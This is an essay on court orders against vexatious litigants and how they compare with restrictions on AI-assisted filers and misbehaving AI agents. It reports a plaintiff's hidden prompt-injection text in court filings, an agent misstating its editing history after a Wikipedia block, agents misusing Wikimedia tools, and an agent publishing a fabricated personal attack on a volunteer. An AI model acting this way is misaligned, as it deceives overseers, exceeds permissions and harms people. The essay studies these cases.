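The practice grew out of a mistake in 2014, when a judge managing a man's bankruptcy restricted his access to the courts without telling him beforehand. The judge suspended the order for 30 days so that Alberta's justice minister could comment, but did not give the man the same chance. In 2016 the Alberta Court of Appeal ruled that the province's statute did not let a court impose such restrictions without notifying the litigant.

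The trial court responded with a two-step process that involved no hearing. A judge who saw signs of abuse first made an interim order, which immediately stopped the litigant from starting or continuing cases and set a deadline for a written reply. The same judge then decided whether the reply had answered the concern, as ABlawg (2019), the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, noted. ABlawg's *Challenge to the Queen's Bench Vexatious Litigant Procedure* (2018) counted more than thirty uses of the process by 2018.

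One practical argument for restricting a persistent litigant before a full hearing is that a litigant who learns an order is coming can file many new cases before it arrives. The appeal court accepted this argument up to a point in 2018. According to McLennan Ross' *Bourque v Alberta Lawyers Insurance Association, 2018 ABCA 257*, a law firm's note on the decision, courts may make an interim order to preserve the status quo until a full hearing, unless the order itself causes prejudice in the meantime.

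Two years later, the appeal court was much stricter about final orders. Kennedy's *The Alberta Court of Appeal's Vexatious Litigant Order Trilogy* analyses three cases that the court decided together in May 2020. The court said judges should normally use the statute, which requires persistent misconduct and notice to the minister, and should try closer management of the case first. One of the three appeals came from the same bankrupt man, whom a judge had restricted again. This time the order banned him from using pseudonyms and from giving other people legal advice, though there was no evidence that he had done either. The judge had copied the wording from orders against other people. The man also had to hire a lawyer and pay all the costs he owed before he could sue, which might have prevented him from suing at all. The appeal court cancelled the order.

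Another appeal concerned a landlord named Vuong. An earlier order barred him from representing his own company in court without written permission, but he filed a case for it anyway. A judge restricted him without notice. New evidence on appeal indicated that a language barrier had kept him from understanding the earlier order. The case he filed was not improper, and the appeal court called the restriction "a disproportionate reaction to what happened", according to JSS Barristers' *Vuong Van Tai Holding v Alberta (Minister of Justice and Solicitor General)*.

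None of this ended interim restrictions. In 2025, after a plaintiff named Reagan had brought a series of claims, the trial court barred him from starting any new case without permission and, as JSS Barristers' *Reagan v Birnie-Browne, 2025 ABKB 380* records, directed him to explain in writing why his claims were not frivolous. He then sued one of the same defendants again over the same allegations, and in April 2026 the court stayed (paused) the new case. Under the court's procedure, as the law firm Miller Thomson describes it, the person has 14 days to submit at most ten pages, and the other parties have seven days to answer at the same length. The appeal court said in 2024 that this route, which has no oral hearing, is for exceptional cases, according to Lawson Lundell's *Procedure Under Civil Practice Note 7 Represents an Expedited Means of Striking*.

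Miller Thomson reports that Alberta's judges now prefer to issue what they call limited civil restraint orders rather than declare someone a vexatious litigant. The term comes from England, where a limited order covers a single case. The order against Reagan was wider than that. A 2026 order against a woman who kept trying to undo the sale of a house fits the term better. She needs permission only for filings about that sale, either in her existing actions or against the people involved.

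Hearing the person before imposing restrictions can take years. In a road-accident dispute described in Canadian Lawyer's *Alberta Court of Appeal refuses to let doctor and his family appeal*, the defendants asked for restrictions under the statute in May 2022. The court put off the question until the accident cases had finished, and imposed restrictions in January 2025. An interim order can spare defendants from answering hopeless claims during the wait. It seems fair if it covers only the repeated dispute and the court rules on the person's reply within weeks. It is much harder to justify if it bars someone from every court before anyone has heard their side, because a mistaken order then blocks any case they need to bring in the meantime.

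### Do the orders work?

The evidence on whether filing restrictions work is thin. No study appears to have compared how much people file before and after an order in England, California or Alberta. Jacob notes that nobody has counted the vexatious litigants in the United States, partly because courts define them so differently.

Some lawyers have still claimed with confidence that restrictions work. Mondaq's *An Alberta Response To The Rise In Vexatious And Abusive Litigation* concluded that the province's new procedure had "effectively halted" abuse, because judges had stayed the litigation at the first step in every reported decision so far. This shows that judges were using the procedure, but it doesn't show how many hopeless cases people tried to file.

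In many individual cases, the order only partly worked. Neiman Nix, a former professional baseball player who sold health supplements, sued repeatedly over an investigation that Major League Baseball began in 2013. *The Vexatious Litigant Problem* (Rust, 2024) counts nine lawsuits in four states. More than four years passed before any court penalised him. A federal court in California ordered him and his company to pay $137,446.25, held them in contempt when they did not pay, and required him to get permission before filing related lawsuits in its district. A Texas court did the same for its district, and an appeals court extended that order to its whole region. According to Rust, the orders kept Nix from refiling in the districts that issued them but did not stop him from suing elsewhere. Jacob describes a similar case, that of Jonathan Lee Riches, who filed thousands of lawsuits and found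 a new court whenever one restricted him.

The same thing can happen between courts in one country. Other courts had made two extended orders against the father in the Court of Protection case, but neither applied in the Court of Protection. One was still in force in October 2024, when Poole called the father's first application there hopeless.

Other litigants come back to the same court. An Alberta man named Tican had started 69 proceedings there since 2007, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Clarification for litigants who have been declared vexatious*. He agreed to restrictions in 2017, brought two more actions in 2020 and 2021, and came under interim restrictions in 2022. Another Albertan, under an order since July 2022, sued without asking permission. The defendant told the court, which struck out the claim (Carolino, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal says Victims Bill of Rights doesn't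 apply to*). That order saved the defendant from a full lawsuit, but only after the defendant noticed and reported the breach.

These examples probably make the orders look worse than they are. A litigant who obeys an order and stops suing produces no further judgments, so nobody writes about them. Some of those people might also have stopped without an order, because they ran out of money or lost interest. A researcher could use England's public lists to identify everyone under an extended or general order and compare their filings for a few years before and after it. The comparison would need to include courts that the order did not cover, because otherwise a litigant who had started filing there instead would be counted as a success.

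### Filing under another name

A litigant can also try to get around an order by pretending to be someone else. Tanya Dunstan needed permission to sue in New Zealand because she was under a civil restraint order. She filed a case in the High Court as Melanie Rolls without asking for permission. A judge struck the case out, and the Court of Appeal would not accept her appeal for filing. Then someone giving the name James Donellan asked the Supreme Court to hear the matter directly, on behalf of two other people with an interest in it. The deputy registrar turned Donellan away, unsure whether he was a separate person or another of Dunstan's pseudonyms.

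Kós (2026), in *Re Dunstan*, decided that a third person, Donellan, could not revive Dunstan's case by taking it over, because Dunstan had started it in breach of her order. For a software agent, the equivalent would be an identity reset, and the ruling offers a useful answer to it. The court did not have to prove who Donellan was, because it could trace the case back to a filing that had needed permission. Tracing would not help against the mother in the Court of Protection, who could bring a new application of her own. Dunstan's order held, but enforcing it took decisions in three courts.

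Kitzinger describes a cruder attempt from 2022. A judge in the Court of Protection had warned a man that he risked an order if he made any more applications. The next application bore the signature of the relative the case was meant to protect, who lacked the capacity to make it. The judge, Mr Justice Cohen, left the decision on an order to a later hearing, remarking that in his experience such orders often seem "to be more trouble than they are worth".

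### More laws or fewer orders?

Jacob wants every American state and the federal government to adopt the same vexatious-litigant law. Only twelve states have one, and she argues that this lets people take their lawsuits to wherever the rules are weakest. Her main example is a Connecticut woman a journalist called Charlotte. The father of Charlotte's son filed more than 56 motions against her in family court, along with complaints and appeals, which Charlotte said cost her over $515,000. A judge eventually stopped him from applying for new restraining orders, but only in the family court. Connecticut has no vexatious-litigant statute, and Charlotte feared that he would keep filing elsewhere.

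Jacob prefers the Texas statute as a model. It has three tests. A judge can find a self-represented plaintiff vexatious for bringing at least five cases in seven years that they lost, left pending for two years or had thrown out as frivolous. A judge can also do so if the plaintiff repeatedly reopens a decided case against the same defendant, or if another court has already found them vexatious on similar facts. Jacob would drop definitions that rely on words such as "habitually", because they leave too much to each judge's discretion. She cites a study that asked 300 federal judges whether to impose sanctions in ten invented cases. The judges split almost evenly on six.

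Consistency is worth having, but a count of lost cases may be a poor way to get it. Jacob cites research showing that about 42% of the people who filed civil cases in federal district courts in 2016 and 2017 had no lawyer, and that self-represented parties are three times as likely to have their cases dismissed on the pleadings, before any evidence is considered. A person with five sincere but badly drafted complaints could meet the Texas test. The NSRLP, a Canadian project for people who represent themselves, warns that the people courts label vexatious almost always lack a lawyer. It intervened in the bankrupt man's 2020 appeal in Alberta to ask judges to be more careful.

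Courts sometimes restrict people wrongly. All three of the Alberta appeals in 2020 succeeded at least in part, and the Ninth Circuit cancelled the first order against the Ringgolds. Such cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people with the strongest grounds are the most likely to appeal, but people who can't afford to appeal a bad order won't appear in the law reports.

Kennedy thinks the Alberta appeal court was right to insist on the statute, but he worries that trial judges might become too cautious with milder measures, such as striking out a hopeless claim early or having one judge manage everything a litigant files. He also thinks the court understated how much damage a few people can do. The milder measures deserve more use, because a mistaken one is usually easier to correct.

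Jacob also proposes that every jurisdiction keep a public list of vexatious litigants for other courts to consult, as nine of the twelve states already do. This proposal is easier to defend than her definition, provided that names are removed when the orders end. A judge in another state could use the list to find and read the earlier cases before deciding, and the list would not have to restrict anyone there.

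## What has AI-assisted litigation done to these restrictions?

Filing restrictions developed when litigants had to write each document or copy an old one. A chatbot can now draft a complaint, the document that starts an American lawsuit, in minutes. The litigants are still human, but another filing takes them very little effort, so the courts are the closest thing to a real test of how such restrictions might work on AI agents.

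Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, so the additional self-represented cases increased the total workload.

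Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Cases rose steeply in areas where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely rose in fields such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year before AI, which makes a local cause unlikely.

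Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries. Each entry records a filing, order or hearing, so the number of entries roughly indicates the work involved. They counted only the first 180 days of each case, to compare recent cases fairly with older ones. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more of these early entries per court than before AI. The average per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. If that average had not changed, the total would still have risen by roughly 87%, so most of the extra work came from the increase in cases.

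The cases took no longer to finish, and they ended in much the same ways as before. Self-represented parties clearly won less than 1% of the cases that finished within 180 days, before and after AI.

Shah and Levy ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. After that, the share flagged rose every year, from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so the rate among self-represented people may well be higher than 18%.

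### First-time filers or serial litigants?

The same totals could come from a few persistent litigants filing far more than before, or from many people filing once. Pre-filing orders would help a great deal against persistent litigants but hardly at all against people who file once.

*The New Pro Se*, by Cohen-Sasson, looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. The complaints came from two categories where the rise was especially steep, civil rights and a mixed group called "other statutory". The study scored each complaint on three features associated with AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate of high scores from the later one. That left 13.9% of the later complaints that plaintiffs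 had not written on a standard court form.

Among the flagged complaints, 79.4% came from people whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. Cohen-Sasson concludes that this weakens the theory that serial litigants account for the AI-written complaints.

"First-time" here means only that the filer had not already appeared in the sample, so someone who had sued ten times in state court, or in another category of federal case, would count as new. A second bias probably works in the other direction, because flagged complaints tend to be more recent and the people who filed them had more time to appear in the sample earlier. Even so, fewer of them had. Shah and Levy matched plaintiffs by surname alone, a cruder method, and reached a similar result. They found that existing filers were suing more often, but that this effect was small compared with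 the arrival of new ones. They describe this finding as preliminary.

Persistent litigants can still do harm. About one in five flagged complaints came from a name already in the sample, and the national figures don't lessen the harm to a person whom someone has sued fifty times.

Cohen-Sasson also found that AI-flagged complaints had about six legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others, but were dismissed more often. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. This weakens Justice Brennan's argument in *McDonald* that a court can recognise and deny a hopeless petition in hardly any time. When a complaint is full of citations, someone has to look them up before they know whether it is hopeless.

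### Is AI the cause?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy claim more than their data support. The criticism is partly fair. Shah and Levy write that they do not claim to have identified a causal effect, but their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts similarly says in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has shown that these cases would not exist without AI.

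Georgetown Law offers two other explanations, economic hardship and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. But people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer, so hardship would produce more self-represented defendants, and their number fell. The agencies' retreat fits better. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and some of the people it would have protected may now be suing for themselves. However, the self-represented share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, before the bureau dropped those actions.

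Georgetown Law also distrusts the detection software because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal documents. But Shah and Levy did test it on 800 older complaints, and it wrongly flagged at most one. The software may still miss AI text that someone has edited, in which case the true share is above 18%.

Last, the reply objects to calling self-represented people a burden at all, since AI is the only legal help many of them can afford. It notes that companies use AI too, including to file debt-collection cases in bulk. Statutes like California's would be hard to apply to those companies, because they count only lost cases that a person brought without a lawyer.

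The design of filing restrictions depends less on why people are suing than on how many are. Hardship, weaker enforcement and easier drafting would all bring in many people who have never sued before.

### What recent orders restrict

Courts have also started to restrict individual litigants whose filings contained AI errors, mostly with the tools they already had.

Munchang Choi, a marine surveyor, lost his job at Lloyd's Register Canada in 2023. Canadian Lawyer's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* describes how he took the dispute to a provincial court, to several labour and human rights bodies, and to agencies in the United States and Britain. One of them awarded him C$6,838 in vacation pay, but most of his other complaints failed. In July 2025 Canada's Federal Court removed a set of his documents from its file because they appeared to cite cases that AI had invented, and ordered him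 to pay C$500. A federal labour board had already found that he misrepresented more than 30 legal authorities, according to Law360 Canada's *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*.

In April 2026 the Federal Court declared Choi vexatious. He now needs its permission to start or continue a case there, including four that were already under way, and the registry must reject anything he files without it. The invented citations were a small part of the reasoning. Justice Grammond relied more on the way Choi had repeatedly reopened one dispute in different places, made unfounded complaints against lawyers and ignored the court's rules. The order covers only the Federal Court, so it does not restrict Choi elsewhere, where he had taken most of his complaints. The judge also refused to make him pay the company's full legal costs, reasoning that if a mental health condition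 had caused his conduct, a large bill was unlikely to change it.

Other courts have combined AI errors with older grounds in the same way. In December 2025 a federal judge in Ohio declared a disability-benefits claimant vexatious, dismissed his case and imposed a $1,500 penalty and a three-part filing restriction. The judge pointed to invented citations and the man's repeated failure to appear (Mealey's, *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant*, 2025). Ropes & Gray's *Northern Mariana Islands*, part of the law firm's survey of court responses to AI, describes a pre-filing order there against a plaintiff who had cited invented cases, repeatedly broken the court's rules and made numerous meritless filings.

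Two appeal courts in Florida went further and required a lawyer's signature. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* describes both orders. One barred a man from filing without a lawyer in matters related to a group of probate cases. The other, issued in May 2026 in *Avery*, directed the clerk to reject anything from a litigant unless a member of the Florida Bar had signed it. It also said the court would dismiss the litigant's pending cases unless a lawyer appeared in them. *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026) reports that the filings contained misleading arguments as well as false citations.

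The *Avery* order is hard to defend as narrow. A litigant who needs a judge's permission can get it by having an arguable case, but one who needs a lawyer's signature must also be able to pay a lawyer or find one who will work for free. In 2020, the Alberta Court of Appeal cancelled an order that had a similar condition, among other faults.

Milder conditions can fit the misconduct more closely. In *Prescott v. Beall* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, a man admitted that AI had put false citations in his filings and promised to stop. The judge let him keep filing but required him to state in each new document that he had checked every citation and that it supported his point. Another court sent a self-represented debtor its district's notice on AI, but the debtor kept citing invented cases. According to Ropes & Gray, the court then required the debtor to attach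 a full copy of every authority, with the relevant passages highlighted, and said it would disregard any filing that didn't comply. That condition is easy to enforce because the debtor would have to forge a copy of any invented case.

### Hidden instructions in Connecticut

The most unusual of these orders dealt with an attempt to manipulate other people's AI. In the summer of 2026, a self-represented plaintiff suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut filed documents containing tiny white text on a white background. A person would not see this text, but software would read an instruction to produce output favourable to the plaintiff and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. This technique is called prompt injection.

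In *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, Berman (2026) reports that the court warned the plaintiff about concealed text and called a hearing. The plaintiff then hid more text, and did so again on the morning of the hearing, this time with a greeting and a hidden link to a video. The plaintiff said the first instructions were a citizen's audit of the court's AI systems and the later ones were a joke. Judge Walter Spader didn't believe this. He does not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect, but he held that the attempt itself was wrong.

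Spader withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically. Every document must now be filed on paper and, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), in person. Spader called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". The plaintiff can still pursue the case and file as much as before without asking permission, but prompts hidden in white text on a white page disappear in print. Of the recent orders, this one comes closest to a service switching off a single function.

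The plaintiff can also keep using AI. Spader wrote that the court welcomes honest use of it, and he used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision on prompt injection for his ruling.

### Has any court restricted the use of AI itself?

Some judges have banned AI for everyone who files in their court. The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, forbids lawyers and self-represented parties to use AI in preparing any filing, with penalties that include contempt and dismissal. It exempts legal databases and search engines such as Google and Bing. Since those search engines now offer AI-written answers, even a careful person could easily break the rule by accident.

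Disclosure is the more workable approach. *Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* (Graham, 2025), issued by a judge in another Ohio federal court, requires filers to say which parts they prepared with AI, name the product and certify that they have checked everything. Florida adopted a certification rule for all its state courts in June 2026. The rule applies equally to lawyers and self-represented people, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026).

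No court appears to have banned one named litigant from using AI while leaving that person otherwise free to file. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a judge can check whether a cited case exists but cannot see how someone wrote the paragraph around it. Cohen-Sasson also argues against a general ban on AI use by self-represented people, because courts would find it hard to monitor and would enforce it unevenly. Banning one litigant from using AI would also take away something that might help them write a better claim, when the court could directly restrict the false citations or endless repetition it objects to.

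### Information requests written by AI

British public bodies face a similar surge in requests. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask them for recorded information, and they must answer unless an exception applies. Section 14 allows them to refuse a request that is vexatious or repeats an earlier one.

In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information requests, published *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. It says that staff who handle requests have found AI-written ones long, repetitive and broader than the requester probably meant. They may also cite rulings that do not exist. None of this makes a request invalid, and using AI is not enough to make it vexatious. Staff should usually start by asking what the person wants and helping them narrow the request.

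An authority may consider refusing a request if the requester is using AI to ask repeatedly for much the same information, to pursue a matter the authority has already told them is closed, or purely to disrupt its work. It could consider refusing on the same grounds if the person wrote the requests without AI. If staff suspect that a bot is making requests with no human involved, the ICO refers them to its guidance on what counts as a valid request, which also covers false names.

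Under the ICO's list, authorities may also consider refusing when a group of people use AI to send a high volume of related requests as part of a campaign, even if no member of the group has a history of abuse. This goes beyond what a pre-filing order can do. But the requests must be connected, and most of the new plaintiffs in American courts seem to have nothing to do with one another.

### Many people filing once

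A pre-filing order depends on one person's record, so it cannot stop anyone's first bad case. If the federal courts had blocked every complaint from a plaintiff already in Cohen-Sasson's sample, roughly four in five of the AI-flagged complaints would still have gotten through. Real orders would block far fewer complaints, because most people who sue twice have done nothing to justify an order.

Orders such as England's limited civil restraint order would help more within a single case, where early docket entries rose by 38%. The effect would still be partial, because docket entries include the judge's own orders and the other side's filings, and cases where everyone had a lawyer also became 23% busier.

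AI mainly lets the persistent minority file faster. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a lawyer recalls getting responses to her side's filings "within an hour". The courts took more than four years to penalise Neiman Nix, the former baseball player. A litigant with a chatbot could do similar damage in a few weeks, and the judge would still have to give notice, read the filings and list what was wrong with them. The Connecticut court acted within two weeks of the first hidden text, but it had only a handful of documents to examine and the misconduct was easy to prove. England's practice of labelling each hopeless application as it fails looks more valuable when filings arrive this quickly.

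Charging people to file, as the US Supreme Court did with McDonald, would do little to reduce the number of filings, because most self-represented plaintiffs already pay the $405 it costs to start a federal case. The share with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards.

The measures that address volume apply to everyone. Cohen-Sasson prefers changes on the court's side to restrictions on litigants, and suggests training staff and sorting new cases faster. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or relaxing the guidance that stops federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. They also cite *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023, a surge it attributed to AI. It could not read them all, so it temporarily stopped accepting stories from anyone. A federal court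 cannot stop accepting cases in this way, and although an online service usually can suspend access, it would shut out every user who had done nothing wrong.

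## How do services restrict misbehaving AI agents today?

An online service can usually stop one AI agent without closing to everyone. In roughly increasing order of severity, it can limit how fast the agent sends requests, take away a single permission, suspend the agent, revoke its credential or block the operator behind it. Services follow much less procedure than a court when they impose these measures, and they vary widely in how much evidence they provide and whether anyone can respond to it.

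### Limiting the rate

A common way to throttle an agent is the token bucket, a counter that the service keeps for each agent. Every request uses one token, and the service adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request.

Suppose the bucket holds 100 tokens and the service adds 10 a second. An agent that sends 50 requests a second, at one token each, drains a full bucket by 40 tokens a second and empties it in 2.5 seconds. After that, the service accepts only 10 of every 50 requests. Someone clicking through the same service by hand would not notice the limit.

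In those first 2.5 seconds, however, the service has accepted 125 requests, 100 from the full bucket and 25 from the added tokens. That is harmless if the agent was reading web pages but serious if it was deleting files. Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that rate limits set for human users may react too slowly to agents. One remedy is to require more tokens for dangerous requests. If a deletion uses 50 tokens, the agent can make two at once and then only one every five seconds.

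A rate limit also applies regardless of what the agent requests. In the same example, an agent sending nine hopeless requests a second would never run out of tokens, and the service would accept 777,600 of them a day. The Wikipedian reports that TomWikiAssist, the agent Wikipedia blocked in March 2026, kept to the pace of a human editor, so a rate limit would probably not have stopped it.

Throttling works better when volume is the problem. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic throttled its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025 after saying some users were abusing it by running it around the clock.

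### Removing a permission or disabling an agent

A service can block one kind of request if only that kind causes trouble. Silverlock gives the example of a finance agent that collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two company ledgers and posts a summary to a messaging channel. The agent can also contact a vendor's support desk. Before the agent receives the protected data, the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and the support desk so that it can't leak the data there. The agent can still post the summary, but it regains the lost permissions only in a new task that someone has authorised.

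Silverlock's switch is a precaution that applies to agents that have done nothing wrong. A service could also use it after abuse, but the restriction could still be too broad. Silverlock predicts that a coarse policy will refuse harmless actions along with harmful ones.

An administrator of Entra, Microsoft's identity system, can suspend an agent by disabling it but keeping its record, so that someone can investigate and perhaps switch it back on. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that the administrator can also disable a blueprint, which is the template for a whole class of agents, or stop every agent in the organisation from signing in. Microsoft recommends first testing the organisation-wide policies in report-only mode, whereas a judge has no comparable way to test a filing restriction. In this mode, the system records what it would have blocked but lets everything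 through.

Microsoft warns that broad blocks may cause agents people depend on to fail without a clear explanation. It also warns that teams may respond by building agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents. Blocks can also be incomplete, because some agents have a separate user account as well as an agent identity, and a policy that covers one does not cover the other.

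A disabled agent's permissions stay on file. Microsoft notes in its security recommendations that if someone re-enables the agent, even by mistake, all of its permissions return without new approval. That is convenient if an investigation cleared the agent, but dangerous if one of those permissions was the problem.

Microsoft requires every agent to have a human sponsor, who can authorise a suspension during an incident. Its software also rates each agent's risk, using signs such as a sudden jump in sign-ins or repeated failed attempts to reach resources. An organisation can set a policy to block high-risk agents automatically. These tools help an organisation control agents in its own directory, but they don't give a site like Wikipedia a sponsor to contact when a stranger's agent starts editing.

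### Why a revoked agent can keep working

Many systems give an agent two kinds of credential. The agent uses a long-lived credential to prove its identity and obtain short-lived access tokens (unrelated to the tokens in the bucket), then presents an access token with each request. The service often checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, without checking with the system that issued it whether the agent still has permission.

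Revoking an agent's long-lived credential stops the agent from getting new access tokens, but a token it already holds may work until it expires. For example, if an agent gets a one-hour token at 9:00 and an administrator revokes its credential at 9:10, the agent can continue for another 50 minutes. At ten requests a second, it can send 30,000 requests in that time. If tokens last five minutes, it can send at most 3,000 after the revocation.

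Silverlock recommends credentials that expire no later than the agent's task, which often means within minutes. A service could instead check every request with the issuer. Revocation would then take effect immediately, but each request would be slower, and an outage at the issuer could lock out every agent. Delayed revocation is less of a problem for a website that runs its own accounts, because it can check whether an account is blocked before accepting the next edit.

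### Blocking the operator

The most severe measure is to close the account of the person or company running the agent. That operator may then lose everything else they do on the service, including work that involves no agent.

Some websites block all AI agents, including those that have not misbehaved. Siebenmann (2026), in *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent*, tells visitors that he blocks AI agents whether or not a person is behind them, and that they can contact him if his filter has misidentified their software. Such a rule requires no record of abuse, so it has little in common with a vexatious-litigant order. Cases where a service restricted particular agents or operators for what they had done are closer comparisons.

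### An unapproved bot on Wikipedia

Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had written articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, for skipping an approval step. It did not have to show that the articles were wrong. After volunteers flagged one article on 6 March 2026, the agent posted on its talk page that it had not applied for the approval Wikipedia requires of bots. An administrator blocked it under the rule on automated editing at scale, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Wikipedia's wider ban on AI-written text came later that month, after editors approved it by 40 votes to 2.

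The evidence was strong, because the agent had admitted breaking the rule and Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit. Gizmodo reports that the agent called the block fair on its blog. In the same post, the agent objected that nothing had triggered the block after weeks of accurate editing. But The Wikipedian dates the account's first edits to the first week of March, so the agent had been editing for less than a week when volunteers flagged it. This is a good reason to rely on a service's records over an agent's account of its actions.

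Wikipedia editors questioned TomWikiAssist, giving it a chance to explain, before they blocked it with no end date. Blocked editors normally ask for reinstatement on their own talk page, but Wikipedia closed that page to the agent after it accused an editor of, among other things, calling it a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's blog: "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply." Closing the page saved volunteers from a long argument with software, but it also removed the usual route for an appeal.

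The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, kept a more formal record in a later case. In October 2026 it published a report on OpenAI agents that had broken its rules, along with a data file of their attempted edits. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes edits in which agents tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried, unsuccessfully, to use the foundation's note-taking tool in the same way. A reader can go through the file edit by edit and use the report to see what was wrong with the edits, much as the appeal judges did with the list of filings in *Ringgold-Lockhart*.

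### Google cuts off OpenClaw users

In February 2026 Google restricted some subscribers to Antigravity, its platform for writing software with AI agents. They had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents on one's own computer. This let OpenClaw use Google's Gemini models through subscriptions that Google intended for Antigravity.

Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, wrote that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers. He acknowledged that some of the people Google cut off hadn't known they were breaking the rules, and promised them a way to regain access.

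Google's evidence was about the group as a whole. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Mohan said proxies accounted for more than 90% of the traffic in many cases. This is a plausible reason to act, but an individual subscriber can't tell from it which requests broke the rules.

One subscriber described the result in *Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum. After a first suspension, the subscriber assumed that OpenClaw was the cause, acknowledged Google's policy on outside tools and got access back in three days. Google then suspended the account again, and the subscriber blamed a different add-on, which had been sending automatic messages to trigger early resets of a usage quota. This second guess may also be wrong, but if it is right, one line naming the offending requests might have prevented the second suspension.

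In *Second Ban After Removing All Third-Party Tools*, Kunisch similarly describes overlooking one connected tool. The appeal form had no room to explain this, so Kunisch posted on the forum, where someone replied by quoting the terms of service.

Other users complained that Google gave no warning. One forum post, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, described automated bans arriving in daily waves. Another user reported fixing the offending setting the evening before Google blocked the account (*Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*). These people wanted their access back, so their posts are weak evidence about any one case. But Mohan admitted that some users didn't know the rule, which makes the complaint about warnings more believable.

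Google said it had cut off access only to Antigravity, not to Gmail or its other services. But some users said they had also lost access to Gemini CLI, a separate Google coding tool, and a few said they had lost their whole Google account. PiunikaWeb reproduces an email notifying one of them that Google had disabled the account for a policy violation. The email didn't mention OpenClaw, so Google may have disabled the account for another reason.

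Google later announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts" on the forum (*Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*). This restored access for deliberate rule-breakers as well as people who had made an honest mistake. It also didn't settle what would happen after another violation. The terms quoted to Kunisch allow suspension or termination for using outside tools, without distinguishing a first violation from a second. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user whose access had returned reported losing it again on 1 April, possibly after repeated attempts to restart Google's own software when it got stuck.

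OpenClaw's creator had joined OpenAI, one of Google's main rivals, about a week before the restrictions, and VentureBeat argues that Google was protecting its commercial interests as well as its servers. The overload may have been real. But unlike a judge, a service may compete with the supplier of the agent it restricts, which gives outsiders more reason to want to see the evidence.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

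Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to its code through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Shambaugh rejected the change and explains why in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The project requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and he had set this task aside for inexperienced programmers. He had spent more time preparing it for them than it would have taken him to write the code himself.

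The agent responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition. The agent had researched his past work and searched for personal information about him. Shambaugh complained that the post also presented invented details as fact, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which preserves part of his first account.

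Shambaugh replied to the agent in the public discussion of the rejected code. He said that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how this new kind of situation developed. He added that a contributor who disagreed should ask for clarification. The agent and its operator therefore got a clear warning and a reason for it.

The drawback of holding off was that the agent stayed active on other open-source projects (Willison, 2026), although it apologised. Its operator left it running for six days after the attack. When the agent reported the angry response, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional".

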